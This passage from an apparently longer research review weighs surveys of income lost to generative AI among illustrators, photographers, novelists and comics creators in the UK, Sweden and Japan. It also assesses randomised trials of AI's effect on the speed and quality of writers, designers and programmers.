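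Collett had criticised the government's copyright plans in The Bookseller just before the survey opened, which may have attracted novelists who agreed with her. But not all respondents were hostile to AI. A third of the novelists used it in their writing process, mainly for tasks such as looking up information, and 80% of all respondents thought AI benefited parts of society.

The UK comics survey ran in autumn 2025 and received 689 responses. Former UK Comics Laureate Hannah Berry led it, and the Association of Illustrators, the Society of Authors and a comics group released the results together, according to Comics Beat's *Comics creators struggling despite a thriving industry*. Only 4% of respondents used generative AI to make comics, but 36% "believe or know they have lost work or income" because of it, in The Daily Cartoonist's wording.

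The Swedish Illustrators' Association reports that 42% of its members had lost jobs or income to AI, up from 30% two years earlier. *AI displaces illustrators in Sweden* (Aliyeva, 2026) gives no sample size, so the rise may be partly noise. The article also quotes Hannah Albrektson, who has written more than 15 children's books. In her experience, commercial jobs for magazines, advertising and packaging disappeared first, and companies now bring in an illustrator only for the final stages. This final-stage work resembles the redrawing jobs that British illustrators reported.

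### Two Japanese surveys

The largest survey produced the lowest figure. The Freelance League of Japan collected 24,991 answers online in October 2025 from manga artists, illustrators and other creatives. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12% had lost at least 10% of their income to generative AI over the past year. Of all respondents, 9.3% lost between 10% and 50%, and 2.7% lost more than half.

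The newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association asked a similar question of about 300 visual creators in March and April 2026. According to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22% said their income had decreased in the past year because of generative AI, 9% said it had increased, and 49% saw no change.

Nikkei's 22% is nearly twice the League's 12%, but the two surveys are closer than they seem. Of the 22%, one in five had lost at least half their sales. That is about 4.4% of the whole sample, or 13 people. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%, a range that includes the League's 2.7%. Much of the gap between 12% and 22% could therefore be people with small losses, whom Nikkei counted and the League's headline figure left out.

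### Why the figures run from 12% to 58%

| Who answered | When | Answers | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK photographers | January 2026 | about 600 | Lost commissioned work to AI | 58% |
| UK illustrators | 2026 | 549 | Lost work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| Swedish illustrators | reported May 2026 | not given | Lost jobs or income | 42% |
| UK novelists | February to May 2025 | 258 | AI has already reduced income | 39% |
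| UK comics creators | autumn 2025 | 689 | Believe or know they lost work or income | 36% |
| UK illustrators | January 2024 | part of 787 | Have lost work due to AI | 26% |
| Japanese visual creators | March to April 2026 | about 300 | Income fell in the past year because of AI | 22% |
| Japanese creatives | October 2025 | 24,991 | Lost at least 10% of income in the past year | 12% |

The two figures at the bottom of the table count a fall in income over one year, and most of the others count any loss so far. A photographer who lost one £200 job to an image generator in 2023 and has been busy ever since would be in the 58% but not the 12%. The British surveys also count people rather than amounts of work, so losing one job counts the same as losing twenty. A Malaysian voice actors' guild tried to measure the amount of work lost and estimated that AI had taken as much as 30% of what was available,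 according to SmarterArticles. This report doesn't cover voice acting, but illustrators' associations could ask the same question.

Results also vary by profession. The Society of Authors found a ten-point gap between translators and illustrators who answered the same questions in the same month. Photographers, novelists and manga artists differ further in who their clients are and what AI can make for those clients.

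Self-selection among respondents probably raises all of these figures, but it doesn't easily explain why the Japanese ones are lower. The Freelance League also campaigns, for rules on training data, compulsory labels and payments to creators, and 88.6% of its respondents saw generative AI as a threat to their livelihood. Even so, only 12% reported losing a tenth or more of their income. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how the question was asked, although Japanese clients may also have been slower to replace people.

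The Japanese surveys are therefore the better guide to how many creatives have lost substantial income. The British surveys are enough to show that some clients are replacing people. Several hundred illustrators and photographers have reported losing work this way, and it would be strange if nearly all of them were wrong.

### How a respondent can know

An illustrator can be sure she lost work to AI if the client tells her, or if a generated picture appears where hers would have been. Ain Moses, a 25-year-old illustrator in Malaysia, could be sure because a publisher hired her to draw and then had her write prompts and edit the results, according to SmarterArticles.

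Most lost commissions leave less evidence of their cause. A client who stops calling may have turned to an image generator, a cheaper illustrator, or a colleague who can draw, or may have cancelled the project. The New Publishing Standard's *The UK Comics Creators Research Report 2026 tells us a little*, a hostile essay on the comics survey, argues on these grounds that the 36% figure measures how creators see their situation and does not show the cause. The survey's wording is open to this criticism because it groups creators who know they lost work to AI with those who believe they did.

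But people can also lose work to AI without suspecting it, because an art director who generates a small picture for a newsletter doesn't write to the illustrators she might have hired. Another, weaker argument in the essay is that the tools able to produce professional comics were recent and too expensive for most creators. That may help explain why only 4% use them, but it is hardly relevant to lost work, because the client who replaces the artist pays for the tool.

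The causes of lower income are even harder to identify. When Nikkei asked respondents whose income had fallen why, 40% said that clients had replaced orders with AI, and 24% named competitors' use of AI. A freelancer may see clients replace her work, but she usually has to infer competitors' use of AI from lower prices and lost bids. Incomes can also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports slowing income growth among the 1,500 respondents worldwide to an annual survey of working life by the illustrators' directory Hire an Illustrator. Someone whose income is falling, and who keeps reading that AI is the cause, may reasonably but wrongly blame AI.

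Surveys could reduce guesswork by asking respondents whether a client told them they had lost work to a generative tool, they saw the generated picture, or they drew their own conclusion. The Association of Illustrators partly addressed this by limiting its financial estimates to people who knew they had lost work. Surveying clients would also help, because they know why they didn't commission anyone.

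### What repeated surveys add

If a survey draws similar respondents and uses the same question each time, its bias should stay roughly constant, so the change from year to year can be informative even when the level isn't. In practice the samples shift. The photographers' figure was 30% in September 2024 and 58% by February 2025, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. Doran describes the same change as an increase "by 21 per cent", which doesn't match the 58% figure: it gives 51% if read as percentage points and about 36% if read as a relative increase.

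A near doubling in five months is hard to explain by a change in the market. During those months the government opened its consultation on copyright and AI, and the association held a meeting for members and drafted letters for them to send to MPs. The campaign could easily have led more of the members who had lost work to answer the survey, and could also have led members to attribute old losses to AI.

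A year later the figure was still 58%. If the question was whether photographers had ever lost work to AI, the share can't fall among the same people, so a flat figure implies that hardly any lost work to AI for the first time during 2025, unless the sample changed. The worst-hit photographers may have left the profession and stopped answering, but many would have had to leave to hide much of a rise. If 10 more photographers in every 100 had lost work, taking the share from 58% to 68%, about 24 of those 68 would have had to leave to bring it back down to 58%.

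By the same reasoning, if the same illustrators had answered in both years, about one in five of those who had lost no work by 2025 would have lost some by 2026 (14 of every 68). This is only a rough estimate, because the association recruited differently the second time. Sweden's figure also rose, from 30% to 42% over two years, and the two results together make a real increase among illustrators more likely than not.

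Readers can also mistake old figures for current ones. In January 2026 the two associations, with the Society of Authors and two other bodies, launched a joint report based on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* gives the report's figures for the Society of Authors' illustrators and translators as 26% and 36%, the same as in January 2024.

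A panel, which follows the same people over time, would remove most of these doubts. Every six months, members would report how many commissions they completed, what those commissions paid, and how many others clients told them had gone to AI. Those who left could say why. None of these surveys is a panel, but the organisers of the comics survey also ran an edition in 2020, before the image generators opened to the public. They can compare creators' earnings before and after, although Brexit and the rise in living costs also came between the two editions.

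## Experiments with writers and designers

Randomised trials avoid a weakness of the surveys of lost work, which rely on people guessing what they would have earned without AI. But most trials with writers and designers lasted under an hour, and few participants made their living from the kind of work the trials involved.

### Short writing tasks

Noy and Zhang ran the best-known early trial in January and February 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it on the second one. The other half signed up for an unrelated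 program, so that both groups had the same hassle. Experienced people in the same occupations then graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

Access to ChatGPT cut the average time on the task by 40%, from 27 minutes to about 16, and raised quality by 18%. These figures probably understate the effect on people who used it, because a fifth of those offered ChatGPT did the task without it and 10–20% of the comparison group used it anyway.

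The participants added very little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third of those with access to ChatGPT said they handed in its first answer unchanged. Those who edited the text spent an average of 3.3 minutes on it, and longer editing didn't earn better grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, which scored as well as the work of the professionals who had used ChatGPT.

The main early experiment on fiction is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had had help.

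Stories from the group with five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. The raters weren't publishers, so the usefulness scores are amateur guesses about the market.

Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser represented each story's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how close that list was to the average of the others in its group. The increase in similarity was about a tenth of the full range found among unaided stories. AI ideas therefore improved individual stories but reduced the variety available to readers.

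Low stakes may explain some of this. Doshi and Hauser paid nothing extra for creative stories, and *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that people with little to gain may accept the first AI suggestion to finish sooner. Noy and Zhang did pay bonuses for good grades, and most of their participants still relied on ChatGPT's text. But a bonus for quality doesn't reward work for being different from everyone else's, and that difference is much of what a novelist or illustrator sells.

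### Advertisements on a real platform

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) showed their participants' work to the public. In October 2024 they had 2,234 Americans make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned each participant to work with another person or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o, which could chat, edit text, and choose or generate pictures. Sessions lasted 40 minutes, and the best work won $100 prizes. The participants were a cross-section of the US population, so probably few were advertising professionals.

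People working with the agent each produced 50% more ads than people working in human pairs. The published totals imply that a human pair made nearly eight ads and one person with the agent made nearly six. If professionals behaved like these participants, an agency that replaced one of two staff with the agent would get about three quarters of the ads for half the wages. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how many ads one person would have made without a partner.

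A separate group of raters scored the agent teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures 0.14 points lower. The agent teams' text was also more uniform. Everyone chose from the same stock images or generated new ones with DALL·E 3, so the lower picture score doesn't show that people prefer hand-drawn pictures. A second person may have been better than GPT-4o at judging which picture looked good.

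Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well, and the margin of error allows a difference in click rates of at most about 6%. Better-written ads got more clicks, but the agent's 0.32-point advantage in text corresponded to only about 1% more clicks, or 75 across the whole campaign. This is a reason for caution about the quality scores in the other experiments, which did not measure clicks or purchases.

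### Professional designers

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few experiments with working designers. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, they first had 192 students, 84 of them studying design, make a poster promoting a rural county. The students came up with ideas, then finished one design. They were randomly assigned to have an image generator in the first stage, the second, both or neither. The researchers then repeated the experiment using Midjourney with 120 professional designers in a real competition to advertise a farm product from a low-income area. Three design experts scored the work on seven-point scales.

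Professional designers who used Midjourney for ideas scored about 2.7 points higher for novelty at the end of the idea stage than those who worked without it. The gap shrank to roughly 1.6 points in the finished designs. Part of the early gap probably arose because the expert judges were comparing rough sketches with Midjourney's polished pictures. The designers who used Midjourney also spent about 12 minutes longer on ideas.

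Professionals who had the generator only for finishing took 14.6 minutes longer than those without it, and their designs did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Hou and colleagues conclude that experts gain little from the tool at this stage. The extra time is well established, but with only about 30 designers in each group, the study was too small to rule out an improvement. The estimated gain in novelty was 0.6 points, plus or minus about 0.7.

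They attribute the extra time to "expertise fixation", in which experts cling to practised methods that the generator disrupts. As evidence, they report an average of 16.3 revisions during the finishing stage with the generator and 13.0 without. But designers who notice flaws that a beginner would miss also make more revisions, so the extra time could instead come from a skill that clients pay for.

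Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into working screens for apps and websites and saves some designers time. The researchers all work for Figma, which makes design software. An outside research firm recruited and supervised 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who help plan products but don't usually design them. Everyone edited a social media app to match a picture by switching it to dark colours, adding a menu item and building a panel for comments.

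Among people who completed the tasks, those with Figma Make were about 20% faster, and managers accounted for most of the gain. Designers clearly saved time only on the comment panel, where they were 26% faster. Over all three tasks, one of the paper's statistical models estimates that designers saved seven and a half minutes, and another estimates three. Only the larger estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only barely. Figma makes the tool and had an incentive to find a bigger gain for designers, so the study's weak result for them is fairly convincing.

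The task was easier than real design work in that participants had a picture of the finished screen to copy. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that professional projects involve vague, changing requirements and feedback from other people.

### Why weaker workers gain most

*Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) also found that the tools helped weaker participants more than stronger ones. Experts and non-experts wrote ads, and the researchers counted the clicks these received on social media. Some participants used a language model as a ghostwriter, and others wrote their own copy and asked the model for feedback. Feedback improved the non-experts' ads. Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse, apparently because they stayed too close to the model's draft.

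| Experiment | Weaker or less trained people | Stronger or trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Grades up 1 to 2 points out of 7, about 10 minutes faster | Same grades, about 10 minutes faster |
| Doshi and Hauser, five ideas | Novelty up 10.7%, usefulness up 11.5% | Little change |
| Hou and colleagues, students finishing a poster | Novelty up 0.6 points, no significant extra time | No significant gain, about 12 minutes slower |
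| Stewart and colleagues | About 22 minutes faster | 3 to 7.5 minutes faster, depending on the model |
| Chen and Chan | Better ads with AI feedback | Worse ads with AI as ghostwriter |

The simplest explanation for the narrower gap in grades is that ChatGPT did the writing, without making anyone a better writer. In Noy and Zhang's comparison group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. Among those with access to ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.14. If nearly everyone hands in ChatGPT's text, their own ability can hardly affect their grades.

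Strong performers may also have less room to improve, at least on tasks this short. Doshi and Hauser measured creativity by asking each writer for ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. This is a limited measure of a writer's talent, but the writers who scored low on it gained the most. *Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional visual artists, who had worked for an average of 22 years, with 49 non-artists of similar education. Everyone wrote prompts of up to 30 words for Stable Diffusion, first to copy a picture and then to make one as different from it as possible. The artists did slightly better at both. Their copies scored 0.03 higher for similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical and typical scores were around 0.9. When GPT-4o wrote the prompts, it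 matched the artists at copying and on average beat them at making something different, although people produced the best individual pictures. The scores came from software that compares images, so they don't measure whether people would like the pictures.

Professional designers may care most about how they compare with untrained colleagues who have the tool. Stewart and colleagues estimate that managers with Figma Make took only about four and a half minutes longer than designers without it. But roughly a quarter of those managers failed to complete the comment panel, compared with about a tenth of all the designers. An employer could reasonably give managers the simple edits and keep designers for the rest.

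A tool that gives an expert skill to many more people can lower pay, although economists sometimes treat a narrower gap as good news for weaker workers. Experts may lose the advantage that a good reputation gave them in getting hired. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy depends on whether the tools raise wages for lower-paid workers or for people who already earn a lot, which the trial did not measure.

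### What readers prefer

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared passages by three AI models with passages by writers who had a master's degree in creative writing (an MFA). Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated a famous author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 of the MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

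| How the AI produced the text | MFA-trained readers who preferred the AI's writing | Other readers who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | about 26% | about 57% |
| Extra training on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

The second method, called fine-tuning, cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the writers would have charged for a novel-length manuscript. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning short passages into a coherent book. Readers from the general public barely agreed with one another about which passage was better written, so their preference was less uniform than it appears from the percentages.

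Ghostwriters and copywriters often write in someone else's voice, so the results of this task, imitating another author for 450 words, should worry them more than most novelists. The models date from 2024, so even the MFA-trained readers' dislike of ordinary prompted text may no longer hold for current ones.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled 100 comparisons involving 4,582 participants across a wider range of creative tasks and found little or no difference between AI and people working without it. The difference varied with participants' backgrounds, so the average doesn't show how AI compares with professionals.

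### After the tool is gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) used randomised experiments to test whether people keep some of the gain from a language model when they work without it, as they should if they learned from using it. Some participants had the model's help at first, and then everyone worked unaided. People did better while they had help, but afterwards those who had never had it did better than those who had. In a task that called for many different ideas, participants who had received strategies from the model produced a less varied set, both during and after its use.

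D&AD and Rajpal warned about lost skill without the kind of measurement these experiments provide. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether a designer who uses a generator every day for years would learn from it or get worse at drawing. Noy and Zhang followed their participants for longer, but only with surveys. Two months after the trial, 42% of those who had received access to ChatGPT in it had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. This shows that they found it useful, but the surveys didn't test how well they wrote without it.

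### Missing clients and illustrators

Almost all of this research uses isolated tasks set by researchers. *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity* (Sun et al., 2025) found little direct evidence about employees' creativity in real organisations. One large trial was run inside the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 776 participants worked alone or in teams, with or without AI, and teams with AI were three times as likely to produce solutions in the top 10% for quality. But the trial tested product development, which few illustrators or copywriters do for a living.

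Experiments have to simplify, and these leave out much of what determines a creative worker's income. Blind raters don't know who made the picture they are judging, so an artist gets no credit for a style developed over ten years or a record of delivering on time. No client changes the brief halfway through or turns up with an AI-generated draft. Noy and Zhang suspect that employees at real companies sometimes benefit from a consistent personal style, which would make ChatGPT less useful to them than it was in the trial.

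The experiments also leave out fees and demand, since participants got a fixed payment, sometimes with a bonus or a prize. Noy and Zhang speculated that cheaper programming could massively increase demand for it, but they were less sure about advertising. If they are right, evidence that programmers benefit from higher demand won't carry over to copywriters.

None of these experiments specifically recruited illustrators who work on commission. Hou and colleagues' 120 professionals worked in graphic or visual design, and Stewart and colleagues' 50 designed digital products. The 50 artists in Eisenmann and colleagues' experiment come closest, but the paper defines them as people who exhibit or sell their work and doesn't report how many were illustrators. That experiment took participants about 18 minutes on average, and nobody compared the artists' generated pictures with what they could have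 drawn.

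## Randomised trials with programmers

Researchers have run longer and larger trials with programmers than with any other working creatives, partly because programming is easier to measure. Most professional teams keep their code in a version control system, which records every change and who made it. Programmers submit finished work as a pull request, a bundle of changes that a colleague usually reviews before it joins the main program. Researchers can count pull requests without asking anyone how productive they felt. Few illustrators have an employer that could run a trial, but large companies employ thousands of programmers and buy their tools as licences. These companies can give the licences to a random half of their programmers and compare the two groups a few months later.

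### One small program

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial run in May and June 2022 with 95 professional programmers hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork. The researchers asked them to write a simple web server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as possible. They gave GitHub Copilot to 45 programmers chosen at random, and the other 50 worked as usual, with web searches allowed. Participants could see but not change the twelve automatic tests that checked the program, and they were timed until it passed all twelve.

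The programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it, a reduction of 55.8%. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

The main weakness of the Copilot trial is that its task, writing a basic web server, is a common exercise, so the model behind Copilot had probably learned from many examples. Trials with other set tasks have found smaller gains, such as the 21% speed-up in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), which tested programmers inside a company.

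Peng and colleagues paid programmers on a scale from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking over two and a half hours, so the faster programmers earned more. A client paying by the hour would have paid the Copilot users less than half as much as the others for the same program.

### Three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials again tested Copilot, in its 2022–23 version. Demirer told MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the trials, and his team analysed the data.

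The companies chose at random who could use Copilot, or who could use it first, but they couldn't make anyone use it. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up, and it took two reminder emails to reach 42.5%. Across the three companies, 30–40% of developers never tried it. Comparing users with non-users would bring back selection bias, so Cui and colleagues compared developers by whether they had been offered the tool, then adjusted for how many used it. Suppose a company offers the tool to 100 developers, 40 use it, and the average output of all 100 is 10% higher than that of developers who got no offer. If the offer did nothing for the 60 who ignored it, the 40 users must have gained about 25%. This calculation keeps the benefit of random assignment, but it also multiplies any random error in the 10% by 2.5.

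| Company | Trial | Change in users' weekly pull requests | Range allowed by sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined figure gives more weight to the more precise trials, with nearly two thirds of the weight going to Microsoft's. The manufacturer's trial had more developers than the other two combined but gets only about 6% of the weight, because all its teams got the tool within a few weeks of one another. Cui and colleagues left out another Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Including it would lower the combined gain to 21%.

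The 26% estimate is therefore good evidence that Copilot helped, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The gain was modest in absolute terms. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, so a 27% increase is about one extra a month.

Newer and more junior staff gained more, as weaker writers did in the experiments with ChatGPT. They were also more likely to try the tool. At Microsoft, 82% of more recent hires eventually used Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff.

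Cui and colleagues found no sign of worse code at Microsoft, where a larger share of each pull request's reviewers approved it after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, however, the rate at which code compiled successfully fell by 17%. Developers can also submit more pull requests without doing more work, by splitting the same job into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that pull request size stays fairly stable within a company, but a tool that makes small changes easier could alter that, and counting pull requests wouldn't detect the change.

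### Experienced developers in their own projects

The next major trial avoided this problem by fixing each task before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed. METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, ran the trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each job, with equal odds.

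When the flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could use no generative tools. They recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including changes that reviewers asked for. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences between people affected the results less than in a trial that compares two groups.

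The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made the work take 19% longer, with a range from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts forecast 38%.

The simple averages differ by 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted this to 19% because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

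The participants had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. A developer who knows which lines to change gains little from a suggestion, but still has to write the request and check the answer. The participants accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how their projects worked.

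These explanations are plausible but tentative, because a trial of 16 people is too small to separate them. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, but they were slowed about as much as those who had not, so inexperience with the tool explains less of the slowdown than one might expect.

Peng and colleagues' result is compatible with Becker and colleagues', because the two trials tested different kinds of work. Peng and colleagues' programmers wrote a small, standard program almost from scratch, whereas Becker and colleagues' developers changed large, old programs that they knew better than the AI did. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

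The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of February to June 2025, so it is not a sound estimate for current agents. Even then, Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent working alone could often write the core of a task correctly, although it left out documentation and tests that the projects required.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, and the results were hard to interpret. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that 10 of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (estimated range: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

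METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks most likely to benefit were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a trial's result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves five minutes on six of them and 40 minutes on the other four, so the average saving is 19 minutes, or 32%. If she leaves those four out of the trial, the measured saving is only five minutes per task, or 8%.

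Other problems probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. If they abandoned the slower tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look quicker than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the restriction. Developers who let an agent run while they worked on something else found it hard to say how long either job had taken.

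Developers' refusal to work without AI does not prove that it saves them time. Developers in the first trial also believed that AI made them faster, and some said it made their work easier, which is a good reason to like a tool even if it saves no time. METR bases its view that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 mainly on conversations with them. That view is probably right, because the tools had improved a great deal, but the later trial is only weak evidence for the size of the gain.

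### Trials with coding agents

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how a coding agent affects people's understanding as well as their speed. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. A random half used an agent that edited the code directly. The others used a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they still had to write most of the program. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

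The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code, although they understood it less. Most of them would presumably have struggled more with a longer extension, but nobody tested that.

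Beginners with the agent produced programs as accurate as those of better-trained students, but in the chatbot group training mattered. ChatGPT had a similar effect on professional writing, where people's earlier grades stopped predicting their later ones. In both fields, employers who judge applicants by finished work could find it harder to tell who has the skill.

The loss of understanding may not extend to colleagues who inherit the code. Borg (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others later modified the result without AI. The experiment did not detect any added difficulty in changing the AI-assisted code. The two findings are compatible, because people who didn't write a program have to learn how it works in either case.

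Larger trials of newer agents are under way, but their results are not yet published. Stanford researchers registered *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026) in August. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, is giving randomly chosen social scientists access to it. An Ohio State researcher registered *Production with and by AI* (2026), in which participants use an agent to design a web game to sell. That trial may produce some evidence on what buyers want as well as on speed.

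### How fast people feel and how fast they are

The slowdown measured in METR's first trial is out of date, but the gap between how fast developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked matters for every survey that asks creatives how much time AI saves them.

Programmers sometimes underestimate the gain. In Peng and colleagues' trial, they guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured effect. The comparison group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average. In METR's trial, the developers' estimate of the gain fell only from 24% to 20% after they had used the tools for weeks. The guesses in the two trials were fairly close, but the measured effects were about 75 percentage points apart. People seem to have reported a general belief about AI more than their own experience, so subtracting a fixed amount from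 survey answers won't correct them.

The developers in METR's trial could time their work, and the measured slowdown comes from the hours they reported for each task. They misjudged how AI affected their speed because they knew how long a task had taken with AI but had to guess how long it would have taken without it. Photographers who estimate how much income they have lost to AI similarly have to guess what they would have earned without it.

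In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar error outside programming. Across three studies with 2,691 people, one group predicted how long small everyday tasks, such as adding two numbers, would take, and another group did them. The first group expected AI to save 56 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5. They accurately predicted the time needed without AI, but they expected the tasks to take 43 seconds with AI when they took 86, probably because they forgot about writing the request and reading the answer. On the easiest tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

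Experience with AI made the error worse. People told to use AI on two tasks chose it for 45% of later ones, compared with 28% for people who had started by hand, and were more convinced that it was quicker. Real commissions last hours, so the size of the error won't carry over to them, but creatives also use AI for many small jobs, such as drafting emails.

The speed gains people report in surveys can also come from work that hardly matters. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand, for a project that barely needed one. A designer who generates 30 mock-ups instead of drawing three can truthfully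 say that drawing them all would have taken ten times as long, but the client still buys one design.

Even the value figures are doubtful. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR checked the public work of two respondents who reported very large gains and concluded that both had overstated them. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said a survey of the company's staff deserved little weight, partly because accurate answers are hard to get.

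Time saved by one person can also create work for someone else. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers, notes that its question about hours saved left out the time respondents spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. The hours an art director spends sorting through a team's generated mock-ups may likewise offset some of the hours the team reports saving.

In Adobe's survey, 94% of the professionals said that AI helped them produce work more quickly. This is good evidence that they felt faster, but weak evidence of how much time they saved. A retoucher is unlikely to be wrong about a job that used to take an hour and now takes one minute, but smaller differences, such as the 11 minutes in METR's example of an hour's work, are much easier to misjudge.

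### What coding has that pictures and prose lack

Automatic tests matter most because they let Peng and colleagues stop timing as soon as a program worked. Nobody can do that for a book cover, which is finished when the illustrator and the art director agree that it is. Stewart and colleagues came close by holding all participants to the same completion criteria, but the participants were copying a finished screen and didn't have to decide what it should look like.

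Tests help the tool as well as the researcher. A coding agent can run a program, see that it fails and try again without human help. An image generator can't check in the same way whether a face has the expression an author imagined. Agents that rely on this loop may therefore help much less with illustration. Prose lies in between, because software can check spelling, length and some facts, but can't reliably check whether a joke is funny.

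In the projects that METR studied, code had to pass the tests and also satisfy reviewers on style, documentation and unwritten conventions. An illustrator who has worked for the same magazine for years similarly knows what its art director likes. Experts in both fields probably gain less from generative tools on familiar work, and the designers who took longer to finish their posters with Midjourney fit that pattern. The comparison is loose, though, because an image generator can replace a whole drawing, which Cursor could not do with a million-line program.

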